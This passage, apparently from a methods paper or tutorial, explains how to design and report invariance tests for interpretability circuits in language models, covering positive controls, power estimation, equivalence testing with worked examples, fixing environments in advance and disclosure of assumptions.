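Only the cue-based probe tests whether the two prompt sets differ enough. A random circuit or another task's circuit usually fails on set A already, so its failure on set B can't be attributed to the shift. A useful control has to fit set A about as well as the proposed explanation does.

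One rejection of the control is weak evidence of high power, since a test with 50% power would reject it half the time. A better estimate of power comes from drawing many samples of the planned size from each environment, running the whole test on each, and counting the rejections. With 200 repetitions and a true power of 80%, the estimate has a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

### Checking support and task performance

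Before testing the proposed explanation, we should check that the environments have common support in the variables the explanation uses, especially if the test is conditional. We should also check that the model still does the task, because measurements of faithfulness are unreliable when the model is close to guessing.

A test can also reject correct explanations too often. Splitting one environment at random shows whether the false-alarm rate is right when there is no shift, but the errors Patel measured came from strong shifts. Simulated data with a similar shift and a known correct answer is a better check.

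### Equivalence testing

An ordinary significance test assumes that the scores are equal unless the data show otherwise, so it is easy to pass with few prompts or noisy scores. The same is true of Rai and colleagues' noise floor.

An equivalence test reverses the assumption. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, an introduction to the method, explains that the null hypothesis is that the true effect is larger than the smallest one we care about. Medical researchers use such tests to show that a cheaper drug is no worse than an expensive one.

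The standard version is the two one-sided tests procedure, which Lakens, Scheel and Isager (2018) describe in *Equivalence Testing for Psychological Research*. For an invariance test, it works as follows:

1. Choose a margin, the smallest change in the score that would matter, before seeing the results.
2. Test the hypothesis that the score drops by at least the margin.
3. Test the hypothesis that the score rises by at least the margin.
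4. Pass the explanation only if both tests reject at the 5% level.

This is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval for the change to lie entirely within the margin. The upper limit matters too, because a circuit that far outperforms the model is also a poor explanation of it.

Suppose the margin is 0.05, the scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, and the average drops by 0.01. With 200 prompts per set, the standard error is 0.03 and the 90% interval for the drop runs from −0.039 to 0.059. The explanation fails the equivalence test, but an ordinary test shows no significant difference, so the result is inconclusive. With 800 prompts per set, the interval runs from −0.015 to 0.035 and the explanation passes.

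A correct explanation whose score does not change at all also needs enough prompts to pass. For an 80% chance of passing, the margin has to be about 2.93 standard errors:

$$n\approx\frac{(1.645+1.282)^2\times 2\sigma^2}{m^2}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores and $m$ is the margin. With $\sigma=0.3$ and $m=0.05$, we need about 620 prompts per set. With only 200 per set, a correct explanation would pass less than 2% of the time.

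Equivalence testing does not make up for a small shift in the cue. In the 93% case, the wrong circuit's expected gap is 0.016, well within a margin of 0.05. With 2,200 prompts per set, an ordinary test rejects the circuit 80% of the time, but the equivalence test passes it almost every time because the circuit's score is nearly the same in both sets.

The margin therefore can't be larger than the drop we expect if the rival explanation is true. If the drop equals the margin, the test passes at most about 5% of the time under that explanation. In our example, with a margin of 0.05, the cue has to change by at least 0.05/0.8, or 6.25 points. With 200 prompts and a standard deviation of 0.3, the smallest practical margin is 0.088, so the cue has to change by at least 11 points. A pass then multiplies the odds in favour of the correct explanation by at least 0.80/0.05, or 16.

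### Repeating the test at graded distances

A large shift can change the mechanism the model uses, so that an explanation that was right for set A fails in set B. This is a good reason not to make the shift much larger than necessary. In our example, with 200 prompts and no other noise, a 14-point change in the cue already gives about 99% power.

Repeating the test at several distances can help show where an explanation breaks down, depending on what we vary. If we raise the share of prompts without the cue in steps, the average score falls in a straight line whether the circuit relies on the cue or the circuit is right for prompts with the cue and the model handles the others differently. This is because we are averaging two fixed scores in changing proportions in both cases.

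Changing each prompt by a larger amount at each step is more informative. Rai and colleagues did this by moving the question from the first item to the eighth. When the score drops sharply, we can look for a new circuit at that step and test it on the original prompts. If the new circuit works on both sets of prompts, the original circuit was probably incomplete or wrong. If neither circuit works on the other's prompts, the model probably uses different mechanisms for the two sets, and we should limit the explanation to the range where it held.

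### Fixing the environments in advance

Choosing environments after seeing the results can invalidate these calculations. If a test has 80% power in each of five independent environments, a wrong explanation will still pass in at least one of them 67% of the time, and a researcher who reports only that environment will make the explanation look correct. A researcher who looks only for failures can instead reject a correct explanation, which would fail at least one of five tests at the 5% level about 23% of the time.

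Mayo describes a case where selection had serious consequences. Researchers at Duke University developed a model to predict how cancer patients would respond to chemotherapy, and clinical trials used it between 2007 and 2010. A student reported that the developers had removed more than half of the samples, keeping only those that fitted the model best in cross-validation. When researchers at another centre kept the training and test data separate, the predictions were no better than chance.

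The remedy is to write down the environments, the margin and the number of prompts before running the test, and to report every environment tried. Researchers can still explore freely, as long as they use new prompts to confirm what they find.

### What to report

Lin and Liu propose a disclosure rule, adapted from econometrics, for causal claims in interpretability. A paper should state in its abstract whether it makes a causal claim and name the strategy that supports it. The main text should list the assumptions. For each core assumption, it should either include a test or stress test or say what evidence would count against the assumption. It should also explain how the conclusions would change if the assumption failed.

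An invariance test compares results across environments. Its core assumptions are that the new prompts leave the mechanism unchanged, that they change the cues the important rival explanations rely on, and that the score would fall if a rival explanation were true. The positive control tests the third assumption directly.

Lin and Liu checked a small, deliberately chosen sample of ten interpretability papers and found that none had a section on such assumptions. None contained a test that could falsify such an assumption, though three had a partial sensitivity analysis. A further check of 30 papers also found no such sections, but it adds little because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details, so they would have missed a section in the main text.

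Joshi and colleagues list claiming generality from a single distribution as a common mistake. They also had language models compare the strength of 186 claims with the methods behind them. Depending on the model, 34% to 51% of the claims it rated went further than the method allowed. Agreement between raters was only moderate, so these percentages are rough.

Lin and Liu acknowledge that disclosure sections could become a formality. Numbers make this less likely, because a reader can check them. A report of an invariance test should give at least:

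- the rival explanations considered, and how often each cue occurs in each environment
- one overall distance, with its settings and both baselines
- the number of prompts and templates, and the noise in the score
- the power against each rival, and the result of the positive control
- the margin, the confidence interval, and every environment tried

For our example, such a report might read: "The cue occurs in 95% of set A and 45% of set B. With 800 prompts per set, the circuit's score fell by 0.01 (90% interval −0.015 to 0.035, margin 0.05), while the score of a probe that reads only the cue fell by 0.39. At least 95% of the time, the test would reject any rival that scores at least 0.1 lower on prompts without the cue. We did not vary sentence length."
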